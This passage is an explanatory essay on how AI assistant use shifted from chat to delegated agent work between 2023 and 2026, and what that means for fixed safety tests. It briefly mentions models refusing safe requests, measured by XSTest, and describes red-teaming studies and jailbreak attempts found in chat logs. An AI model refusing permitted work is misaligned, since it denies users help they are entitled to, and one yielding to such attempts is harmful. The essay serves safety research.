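# How the use of AI assistants changed from 2023 to 2026, and what that does to fixed safety tests

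## How AI use is counted, and what a fixed safety test is

An AI assistant is a computer program that takes requests in everyday language and responds with text, code or images. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first assistant to reach a mass audience, in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude is a competitor. In the first years, most people used these products for short written conversations. By 2026, some were also giving them whole pieces of work to do, and the companies had published several large studies of what their users do. This change matters for safety testing because developers check a model against prepared requests before they release it, and users may later send very different ones.

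Two requests show how different these uses are. Around six in the evening, someone asks a chatbot what to cook with chickpeas and spinach. (Recipe requests to Claude run at 2.3 times their average rate at that hour, according to the June 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude.) The model writes a recipe, the cook asks what could replace the cumin, and the exchange ends after two short replies. The same evening, a programmer gives a coding tool access to a repository (the folder that holds a software project's files and their history) and types one instruction, to find out why the payment tests fail and fix the cause. The model opens files, runs the tests, changes some code, reruns the tests, and half an hour later reports what it changed.

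The programmer used an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system, a command line or a browser. A task that a user hands over this way, with little exchange along the way, is a delegated task. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) contrasted Codex, the agent for coding and office work that OpenAI first released in April 2025, with ChatGPT as the conversational product. They concede that the distinction is not sharp. In the week before June 11, 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request plus the model's response) and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool.

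The chat window and the coding tool are both surfaces, meaning products through which people use a model. Companies also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. For example, a travel site could use an API to have Claude summarise hotel reviews. Such requests are API traffic, and "first-party" API traffic goes straight to the model's developer without passing through another company's service. Traffic on its own means all the requests a deployed model receives from its users, and the mix of use is the share of traffic that goes to each kind of task.

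Published figures rarely cover all of a model's traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted only consumer plans, leaving out business and education accounts. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic combined the chat window with Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks, and counted Claude Code, its coding agent, separately. Companies do the counting because they hold the logs, though they sometimes pay outside academics to help. Two of the six people who wrote the Codex study worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

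### Four units for the same week

Researchers count AI use in users, conversations, messages or output tokens. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word in many systems, and output tokens are the ones the model generates. The choice of unit can change which kind of use looks largest. In an invented week with 1,000 users, 950 only chat and 50 only use a coding agent. Each chat user has three conversations of four messages, and each message gets a 300-token reply. Each agent user starts four sessions of two messages, and the agent generates 50,000 tokens in response to each message.

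| Unit | Chat | Agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Conversations or sessions | 2,850 | 200 | 6.6% |
| Messages from users | 11,400 | 400 | 3.4% |
| Output tokens | 3.4 million | 20 million | 85% |

The 5% is the better measure of how many people have changed their habits, and the 85% is the better measure of where the model does most of its work. Real data show a similar but smaller gap. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of individual account holders in Johnston and colleagues' data used Codex, yet Codex accounted for 16.5% of their output tokens.

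Each unit also has its own faults. A count of users is a count of accounts. Chatterji and colleagues expect theirs to be somewhat higher than the number of people, since one person can have two logins, and they identify visitors without an account by browser cookies. Counting conversations gives a two-line question the same weight as a three-hour session. Messages undercount delegated work, because people who delegate send few of them. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Tokens can overstate delegated work, because an agent's output includes commands and drafts that no person may ever read, so 85% of the tokens need not mean 85% of the value. The Codex study counts only generated tokens, whereas Anthropic, when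 it measures what a conversation costs to run, also counts the text that the model takes in.

The unit of counting starts to matter once chat and agent use are combined in one total. It seemed to matter little at first. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of the Economic Index, compared counts by conversation with counts by account and found almost the same distribution of use over groups of occupations. But its sample came entirely from the Claude chat window, in December 2024.

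### How a company classifies conversations that its staff do not read

Conversation logs have to be sorted before they can be used for research, but they contain people's medical worries, business plans and names, so the companies have models do the sorting. Anthropic's system, Clio, sorts conversations into groups and lists each group's title, short description and size (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, December 2024).

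Anthropic measures AI use from a random sample, which it can draw in two ways. It can pick conversations at random, so that long and short ones are equally likely to be chosen. Or it can pick individual model replies at random and keep the latest one from each conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. To study general use, Anthropic used the first method to sample one million conversations from one week in October 2024. The published results cover the free and Pro plans but not business customers or the API.

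Clio next labels each sampled conversation with several attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Ordinary code can count the turns, but a model has to summarise what the user wanted in about a sentence, with instructions to leave out anything private. For the chickpea conversation, the model might write "The user asks for a vegetarian dinner recipe and a substitute for one spice."

Grouping uses these summaries, not the conversations themselves. Software turns each summary into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the lists into as many groups as the analyst asks for, often thousands. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for the group. A further round combines the small groups into broader ones, so that an analyst can start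 from "writing assistance" and move down to narrower groups.

After grouping, thresholds remove every group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Handa and colleagues kept a task only if it occurred in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, uses a cut-off of 50 chats as its example. Finally, a model rates each description's privacy from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (entirely general) and drops those with private content.

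Tamkin and colleagues tested the chain on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, and about 1.5% of the summaries still did. Nearly all the final group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. An automated auditor, which was right 98% of the time on a test set, made these measurements. Results from a sample don't prove that the chain always protects privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

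Staff can read conversations in some uses of the system. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the thresholds and the audit, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results back to accounts and read conversations that its systems have flagged. Checking the labels also requires people to read conversations.

OpenAI classifies messages somewhat differently. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, a filter strips personal details from each message, and a model then assigns the message to one of a fixed list of categories. The model is also given up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. No one on the research team saw users' messages, so they checked the labels by comparing the model's decisions with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

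### What the labels get wrong

Clio's labels are usually accurate on ordinary conversations. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 Clio summaries accurate. On an artificial set of 19,476 conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations with several topics, where the model left out some requests. This problem probably matters more in agent sessions, which tend to be long, though the test did not cover them.

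Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set, made up of harmful and unethical requests. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the model's reluctance to deal with such material, which affected both the labels and the test data. The lower accuracy is still a drawback for safety work. Clio is also poorly suited to rare events, because it finds patterns across many conversations, and a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a pattern. Failing to find a behaviour with Clio is therefore not evidence that it is absent. Labels also describe only what people typed, and the log doesn't show why they asked or what they did with the answer.

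A claim that a fifth of use is writing is more reliable than a claim about one narrow kind of writing, because broad categories are measured more consistently than narrow ones. Handa and colleagues sorted use by occupation in two ways, by assigning each conversation directly and by assigning Clio's groups of conversations. The two methods correlated at 0.95 or better for broad categories of occupation, but as low as 0.47 for individual tasks.

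The label also depends on which model does the labelling. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, changed their classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 between two editions. As a check, they reran the new data with the old classifier, which labelled 45% of conversations as automation, compared with 49% for the new one. A four-point rise between two editions could therefore come entirely from a change of classifier.

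### Automation and augmentation; asking, doing and expressing

That class is part of the Economic Index's main division between automation, where the model does the task, and augmentation, where the person and the model work on it together. A classifier sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, or into none if the pattern is unclear.

Automation has two patterns. In a directive conversation, the user hands over the whole task with minimal interaction, for example by asking the model to put a document into a certain format. In a feedback loop, the user mostly reports what happened when they tried the result, for example by pasting in each error message until the program runs. Augmentation has three patterns. In task iteration, the user refines the model's work using their own judgement, for example by asking it to add figures to a good first draft. In learning, the user wants to understand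 something. In validation, the user has done the work and asks the model to check it.

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. The prompt that Handa and colleagues used separates them by whether the correction comes from the environment or from the user's taste. An afternoon spent pasting in error messages therefore counts as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation, even though the person was busy throughout. In June 2026 Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual, which looks more like task iteration by the 2025 wording. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand, 90.7% were the best available choice, but those conversations came from users who had sent in feedback, who may not be typical. They add that people might edit answers outside the chat window, which the logs don't record,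 so the true share of augmentation may be higher than the measured one.

In OpenAI's scheme, Chatterji and colleagues label each message by what the user hopes to get. A message is "asking" if the user wants information or advice, "doing" if the user wants the model to produce something, and "expressing" if it is neither, such as a greeting or a remark about the user's day. For example, a request for advice on recovering from a sports injury is asking, while a request for a recovery plan to print out is doing.

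OpenAI's "doing" category and Anthropic's "automation" category overlap only in part. If somebody drafts a marketing plan with a model over ten rounds, OpenAI would label nearly every message "doing", while Anthropic would label the whole conversation "augmentation". The percentages also have different denominators, because OpenAI labels single messages and Anthropic labels whole conversations. Both schemes date from when people mainly used AI in a chat window, and neither measures the size of the task. A request to translate one paragraph and the programmer's request to repair the payment tests each count as one directive conversation and one "doing" message.

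### What a fixed safety test is

A fixed safety test is a set of prompts or tasks that someone chooses once and gives to successive models to score them for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The prompts might ask for instructions for a weapon, or place the model in a simulated office with access to files it should not open. A person or another model marks each response, and the score is usually the share that fail.

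Keeping the prompts constant lets developers make the comparisons they need between models. If last year's model failed on 3% of the prompts and this year's fails on 1%, the prompts cannot be the reason for the improvement, unless they have leaked into the training data.

However, the score is an average over the chosen prompts, so the choice of prompts can change it a lot. For example, a test might have 500 prompts, of which 450 are chat questions and 50 give the model a command line. If the model fails on ten of the command-line prompts and no others, its score is 2%. If the test had 250 prompts of each kind and the model failed at the same rate on each kind, it would score about 10%. Neither score is the model's failure rate among its users, which also depends on how often they use it for each kind of task.

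Designers can also leave out a kind of use entirely, since tests made before release cover only the problems somebody thought of. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic had tested the model for risks beforehand but accepted that it could not foresee them all. After the launch, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and used the results to revise its safety measures and act against accounts that had broken the rules.

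## 2023–2024: public chat logs and the first safety test sets

In 2023 the companies that sold AI assistants rarely released their logs, so academic researchers gathered conversations themselves. Some ran free chatbots and asked visitors for permission to publish what they typed. Others used conversations that people had posted online. These collections are the main public record of how people used chatbots in 2023 and early 2024, although none is a random sample of users. In the same period, other researchers wrote the first widely used sets of safety prompts for chatbots.

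### Two free chatbots and their visitors

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released one million conversations from a website they ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could chat with 25 different models without paying or registering. They could talk to one model or put the same question to two models side by side. In one mode, Chatbot Arena, the site hid the models' names. The researchers published a regular ranking of the models to keep people coming back. About half the conversations (490,712) went to Vicuna-13B, a freely available model that was the site's default. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two of OpenAI's models, received fewer than 15,000 between them.

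The second collection is closer to ordinary ChatGPT use, because its visitors talked only to OpenAI's models. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) set up two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors had to agree twice to have their conversations published before the chat opened. OpenAI received these requests through its API, even though people typed them into a chat window. About 24% of the conversations used GPT-4, which the researchers had to switch off from July to October 2023 to save money.

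| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April to August 2023 | April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average user message, in tokens | 70 | 296 |
| Turns in English | 78% | 53% |
| User messages that OpenAI's content filter flagged | 3.08% (sample of 1,000) | 6.05% |

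Most of the conversations were very short. In WildChat, about 59% ended after a single exchange, and only 3.7% went beyond ten. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, re-examined the collection to find out whether it could still predict the failures of new models. In their sample of roughly 100,000 conversations, about 67% had two user messages or fewer, and in 3% the user only greeted the model.

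The visitors were unusual too. Zheng and colleagues describe most of theirs as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. A later paper on the English part of the data, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of their visitors worked in IT, since the chatbots were on Hugging Face, and that some online communities were over-represented because their members had shared the link on Reddit. IP addresses placed 22% of WildChat's visitors in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

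An IP address also doesn't reliably identify a person. Some visitors' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, and the problem seems to have grown over time. A larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, has huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users over time, uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity it treats as non-conversational. It still advises caution about any result on individual users.

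### What the visitors asked for

The two collections give very different pictures of what people wanted. Zhao and colleagues classified the first message in each of a sample of English conversations from WildChat. "Assisting or creative writing" made up 61.9%, analysis and explaining decisions 13.6%, coding 6.7%, factual questions 6.3% and mathematics 6.1%. The coding share is surprisingly low for an audience with so many technical people. Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 English conversations and sorted the user messages into 20 groups by similarity, much as Clio does. They report that most questions fell into the five groups about coding and software.

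Some of the gap arises because one team labelled first messages with fixed categories, while the other grouped messages from anywhere in the conversation. Repeated requests probably account for some of it too. Zheng and colleagues found two groups full of near-identical messages that may have come from scripts, and they warn that their topic shares might not match real use. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, maps both collections and shows a distinct cluster in WildChat of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A few people who each reuse a favourite template can shift the percentages in a collection of this size. Neither 6.7% nor "the majority" is a reliable estimate of coding's share of chatbot use worldwide in 2023.

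Harmful requests were a small part of both collections, though the measured share depends on the filter. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic filters over WildChat. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. Most of the messages they read that only one filter had flagged were in fact harmful, so the higher figure is probably closer to the true share for this site. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged. A small number of people sent many of the harmful requests. One text meant to remove the model's restrictions appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

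WildChat probably overstates how often people make such requests in general. Zhao and colleagues point out that an anonymous service may attract people who want to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. Their comparison with ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post online, supports this. OpenAI's filter flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, about one thirty-eighth of the WildChat rate. But ShareGPT probably understates the rate, because people don't usually post their most embarrassing conversations. The true rate for ChatGPT users at the time could lie anywhere between the two.

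Later researchers have sometimes claimed more for WildChat than its creators did. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes it as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". Before sampling, the same study removed conversations that WildChat labels as adversarial or explicit. This is sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but it excludes one of the kinds of use that WildChat records best.

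### What the benchmarks of 2023 left out

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether these tasks resembled people's actual requests to ChatGPT. Their question was about usefulness, but it also applies to safety tests.

To study real use, the researchers took 94,145 samples from ShareGPT. They used GPT-4 to identify each sample's subject, summarise the request in a sentence and then give the task a free-form label. This produced 13,783 task types. Many were duplicates under different names, such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions", so the researchers merged them using rules, text similarity and manual checks. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4's labels and found none entirely wrong.

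For the benchmarks, they used 2,911 Hugging Face datasets, after removing those that were not in English, lacked a suitable licence, involved images or other media, or did not work. They sorted these by task and had GPT-4 label the subjects of ten examples from each.

Two old academic tasks, answering questions and classifying texts, made up more than two thirds of the benchmark collection, while almost every ShareGPT user wanted free-form writing. Over 80% of the benchmark datasets drew on Wikipedia or news, unlike the texts in ShareGPT. Help with code made up 19.9% of ShareGPT, and existing coding benchmarks covered much of it, though they seldom tested requests to simplify a program or suggest how to structure one.

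Ouyang and colleagues then picked out six kinds of request that benchmarks had neglected or had tested in a much narrower form:

| Task | Share of ShareGPT | Example of a real request |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | Explain how a poem uses metaphor |
| Evaluation | 4% | Score a CV out of 100 |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Should we give to local or overseas charities? |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about a father's insults and threats |
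| Planning | 2.7% | A route from London to Nice in an electric car |
| Design | 2.5% | Ideas for a company's logo |

Together these make up about 23% of the samples. Benchmarks existed for some of them, but with much simpler tasks. For example, a planning benchmark might have the model arrange blocks, while the driver going to Nice wanted to drive no more than five hours a day, with stops for charging.

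Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of ShareGPT conversations with benchmark datasets is good evidence that benchmarks lagged behind use in 2023, but weak evidence for the exact shares. Users chose what to upload to ShareGPT. The researchers also split about 51,000 conversations into 94,145 samples because of their length, so a long conversation could count more than once. Every benchmark dataset counted equally, however many researchers used it. The researchers say that their two sources could hardly reflect the full range of real use.

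### The first safety test sets

The safety tests of the period had a different purpose. They asked whether a model would go along with requests that it ought to refuse, or say harmful things when provoked. Five of them show the range:

| Test set | Size | What the prompts look like | User messages per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data (2022) | 38,961 conversations | Open-ended attempts to get the model to say something harmful | Mostly 1 to 4 |
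| Do-Not-Answer (2023) | 939 questions | Questions that a model should decline or correct | 1 |
| XSTest (2023) | 450 prompts | 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones for contrast | 1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (2023) | 100 prompts | Plainly unsafe requests in five areas of harm | 1 |
| HarmBench (2024) | Used on 33 models at its release | Harmful requests, some with a background text or an image | 1 |

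None of the five gives the model a file system, a browser or any other tool.

The earliest of these came out of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk to Anthropic's models and try to make them behave badly. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers chose their own topics, and the most common attacks involved discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

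The open instructions produced uneven coverage. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers, some of whom saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for insulting terms that start with a certain letter. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. The models' training data included some Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for a harmful program. They suspect they might have got some by mentioning the possibility or recruiting more experts.

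Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *Do-Not-Answer* the other way round, starting from a list of harms. They took six published areas of risk from language models, divided five of them into about 60 specific risks, and had GPT-4 write questions for each. They then filled in templates with names or groups and edited questions that were not clearly risky, such as "How can I scare someone?", which a parent planning a game might ask. Six chat models answered all 939 questions. Meta's LLaMA-2 gave three harmful answers, GPT-4 gave 23, and ChatGLM2 gave the most, 85.

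Wang and colleagues left out one area, which covers automation, access and environmental harms. They explain that they had text-only models in mind and assumed that these could not use APIs on their own. The assumption was reasonable for the six models they tested, but it means that even a perfect score gives no information about what a model does when it can act.

They also concede that a model that refused every request would score highest on their test. This was a practical worry in 2023, since some models refused safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts to detect such refusals. A made-up example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by agreeing to everything.

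The other two sets were mainly for comparing models. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), researchers ran 100 prompts on 15 models, with and without a standing instruction to be safe. The instruction helped, but some models still gave unsafe answers. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to compare attack methods as well as models, since earlier studies had each used their own prompts and scoring. The researchers tried 18 methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench sorts requests by topic, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by whether they stand alone or come inside a realistic story or personal situation.

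### A test score beside a rate in use

Zheng and colleagues also built a small safety test from their own logs. They chose 50 conversations in which users had tried to get past a model's restrictions, taking the top five attempts against each of ten models, and gave all 50 to several models. OpenAI's filter flagged 34% of GPT-4's responses and 16% of Llama-2-13B-chat's.

In the full logs, the filter had flagged a reply in 109 of 7,304 GPT-4 conversations (1.5%) and 53 of 29,971 Llama-2-13B-chat conversations (0.2%). The test rate was about 23 times higher than the log rate for GPT-4 and about 90 times higher for Llama-2. This gap is expected, because the researchers had deliberately picked the hardest cases for the test. Llama-2 had a lower rate than GPT-4 on both measures. But no one could have worked out GPT-4's 1.5% in the logs from its 34% on the test without knowing how often users made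 such attempts.

Failure rates in the logs are hard to compare across models because different models attracted different requests. Vicuna-33B received flagged user messages in 23% of its conversations, compared with 3% for Llama-2-13B-chat. A model that fails often in the logs may be less safe, or it may have more users trying to make it fail.

### How well the tests matched the use of their time

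Tests with one message and one reply matched the form of WildChat conversations fairly well, since 59% of those conversations were that short. The tests left out long conversations, but those were few. The tests matched less well in language. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024 and found that 78.5% were only in English. Nearly half the turns in WildChat were in other languages.

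The subjects of the tests matched real use much less well. Only 28 of the 939 questions in Do-Not-Answer (3%) concern adult content, which made up most of the flagged messages in WildChat. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the filter used on WildChat covers categories like sexual content, hate and violence, but not leaked private data or bad medical advice. Still, Do-Not-Answer results would have shown little about how a chatbot handled the harmful requests it actually received.

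I think a safety test should include a larger share of severe cases than real use does. A request for help with a weapon matters even if it comes once in a million conversations, and a test with the same proportions as WildChat would contain hardly any. But choosing severe cases does not help with harms that nobody thought to include.

In a related criticism, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues judged that safety datasets "largely fail to reflect real-world LLM usage", and singled out the growing number of tests built around elaborate attempts to defeat a model's restrictions. Such tests may resemble the behaviour of a skilled attacker, but not that of a vulnerable person who means no harm, such as the ShareGPT user with the threatening father. That user's request contains nothing harmful for a filter to flag, but a careless reply could do real damage. Do-Not-Answer does include 67 questions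 on mental health crises and overreliance, though each is a standalone message.

The review also explains how the mismatch arose. Around half of the 144 datasets were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of prompts written by language models. Very few used natural conversations between people and chatbots. The review is less useful for judging code because it excludes datasets for models that generate code.

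Developers used only a few of the available tests. The same review looked at 29 releases of models that ranked among the best on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety results. Of the 16 that did, 11 relied at least partly on data that outsiders could not inspect. The most common open test, used in eight releases, was TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. The five most popular open tests all dated from 2020 or 2022, and two of them asked the model to complete a piece of text, a format from before chatbots were common. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from earlier ones.

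## 2024–2026: what people ask consumer ChatGPT

Academic researchers could study only the visitors a free chatbot attracted, while OpenAI had the logs of the most popular product. In September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues published the first economics paper based on those logs. By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Most of these messages were unrelated to work, and few were about code. In February 2026, OpenAI began regularly publishing a public dataset called Signals, which now runs to September 2026. The paper's data and Signals overlap for about a year, but they show different growth rates for the use of ChatGPT to find information.

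### The sample and its labels

The main sample in the 2025 study consists of about 1.1 million conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 15, 2024 and June 26, 2025. The researchers picked conversations at random, then one user message at random from each. They excluded deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, logged-out users, people who gave an age under 18, and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Because the sample covers only consumer plans, it also excludes messages that other software sends through the API.

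Some of these exclusions probably lower the measured share of work. A lawyer with confidential files has a good reason to opt out of training, and when a company buys a business plan, its staff's work messages drop out of the sample. Excluding visitors who don't log in may raise the share, since people with a quick personal question seem the most likely to skip the login. Chatterji and colleagues describe these visitors as a minority of users but don't estimate how much any exclusion changes the results.

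A small model, GPT-5 mini, labelled the messages. One prompt asked whether a message was probably part of someone's work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. Another prompt assigned each message to one of 24 narrow categories, which the researchers merged into seven topics. The three largest are:

- **Practical guidance:** advice fitted to the person who asks, including tutoring, how-to questions, health and fitness, and creative ideas.
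- **Seeking information:** facts that would be the same for anyone, including questions about products and recipes.
- **Writing:** producing text, but also editing, summarising or translating it.

For example, asking for the Boston Marathon qualifying times is seeking information, while asking for a training plan suited to one runner is practical guidance.

To check the labels, three OpenAI annotators classified 149 WildChat messages by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

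| Label | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the model and the people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Whether the user seemed satisfied | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The comparison slightly favors the model, because the most common answer among three people is more stable than one person's answer. Still, the work label looks reliable, while the topic label looks clearly less reliable. The model chose seeking information, technical help and self-expression less often than people did, and practical guidance and multimedia more often. OpenAI's figures may therefore somewhat understate the share of information questions and overstate the share of guidance. The model's satisfaction labels agree with people's at close to chance level, so they can support very few conclusions.

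### Personal messages overtake work

In June 2024, ChatGPT's consumer plans received about 451 million messages a day, and 53% of them were unrelated to work. A year later they received 2,627 million a day, and 73% were unrelated to work. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 to 716 million a day, while non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 to 1,911 million.

The share of personal messages rose more because existing users changed what they asked than because new users joined. Chatterji and colleagues found that the personal share among people who had first used ChatGPT by the middle of 2024 rose almost in step with the share for all users. Newcomers contributed too, since each later group sent a higher share of personal messages than the one before. The share of work messages also fell among users of every age.

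This is good evidence that newcomers were not the main cause, but weaker evidence that people's habits changed. The study covers only consumer ChatGPT. A manager whose company bought business accounts and a programmer who moved to a coding agent would both lower the older group's share of work, even if they used AI at work as much as before. Chatterji and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the falling share of technical help, since programming use was growing fast through the API and in agents.

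OpenAI's later paper *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives more direct evidence about individual accounts. It follows a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than in their first four weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because the count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can never fall. Because the data end on May 31, 2026, only accounts from about the first seven weeks of the sign-up period could reach the six-month mark.

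### Writing falls and information rises

The topics changed a lot within a year. These are the shares of all messages according to Chatterji and colleagues:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

Practical guidance, writing and information made up nearly 80% of messages over the whole period. The total number of messages grew almost sixfold, so writing messages roughly quadrupled and technical help messages more than doubled even though their shares fell.

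Within these topics, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages and general how-to advice 8.5%. Computer programming made up 4.2%, compared with about a third of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier Anthropic study. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the two products having different users and partly to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a work task.

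Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%. This contradicts a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people probably post about an emotional conversation with a chatbot more often than about asking one for a recipe. The 1.9% may be a little low, since the classifier assigns too few messages to self-expression, but the error is probably too small to make companionship the leading use.

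Writing was by far the most common use at work, at about 40% of work messages (42% in the paper's conclusion). Among people in management and business jobs, it was 52%. In about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example to shorten a report or translate an email. Practical guidance made up another 24% of work messages. Technical help fell from 18% to just over 10% of work messages within the year.

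People also moved from requesting finished work ("doing") towards asking questions ("asking"). In July 2024 the two were equally common, and just under 8% of messages were "expressing". By late June 2025, 51.6% of messages were asking, 34.6% doing and 13.8% expressing. Classifier error probably doesn't explain asking's lead, because the classifier was somewhat more likely than people to choose "doing". Among work messages, 56% were doing and 35% asking.

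### Signals, up to September 2026

OpenAI published the first edition of Signals on February 20, 2026, using 100,000 messages from each month. The third edition, published on October 26, 2026, uses a million. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), it covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not enterprise accounts or Codex, so it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases".

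According to figures in Search Engine Journal (2026), writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages between July 2024 and September 2026, while seeking information rose from 16.7% to 20.2%. Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025 and made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Seeking information passed writing for the first time in August 2026, by 20.7% to 20.6%, but writing led again in September. The two are now about equally common, and the August lead means little because even with a million messages, chance alone can move the difference between two shares of this size by about 0.13 points in either direction.

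Work-related messages made up 32.2% of the total in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues measured 27% in June 2025, but the two studies sample messages differently, so the higher figure may not reflect a recovery. People may also be looking up more facts at work. The share of work messages seeking information stayed between 10.7% and 12.1% from July 2024 to July 2026, then rose to 13.9% in August and 15.2% in September, though two months are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI also sorts work messages into 165 standard work activities, and by that scheme "getting information" fell in the United States from 11.6% of work messages in early 2025 to 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026. The American figures don't contradict the worldwide ones, but they show that the measured share depends heavily on how a classifier defines the category.

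Work use has also become more varied. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common work activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work messages in the first quarter of 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, was the fastest-growing use in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Its share reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. An image generator released in March 2025 also caused a large spike the following month. That spike faded, but the share stayed above its old level.

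That August 2026 post compares work and personal use in the same period, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT users as a whole are moving from asking to doing, as its title suggests. People are more than twice as likely to request a finished product at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. The 2025 study had already found a gap between work and personal use, as well as a shift towards asking over time.

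### Two answers for the same months

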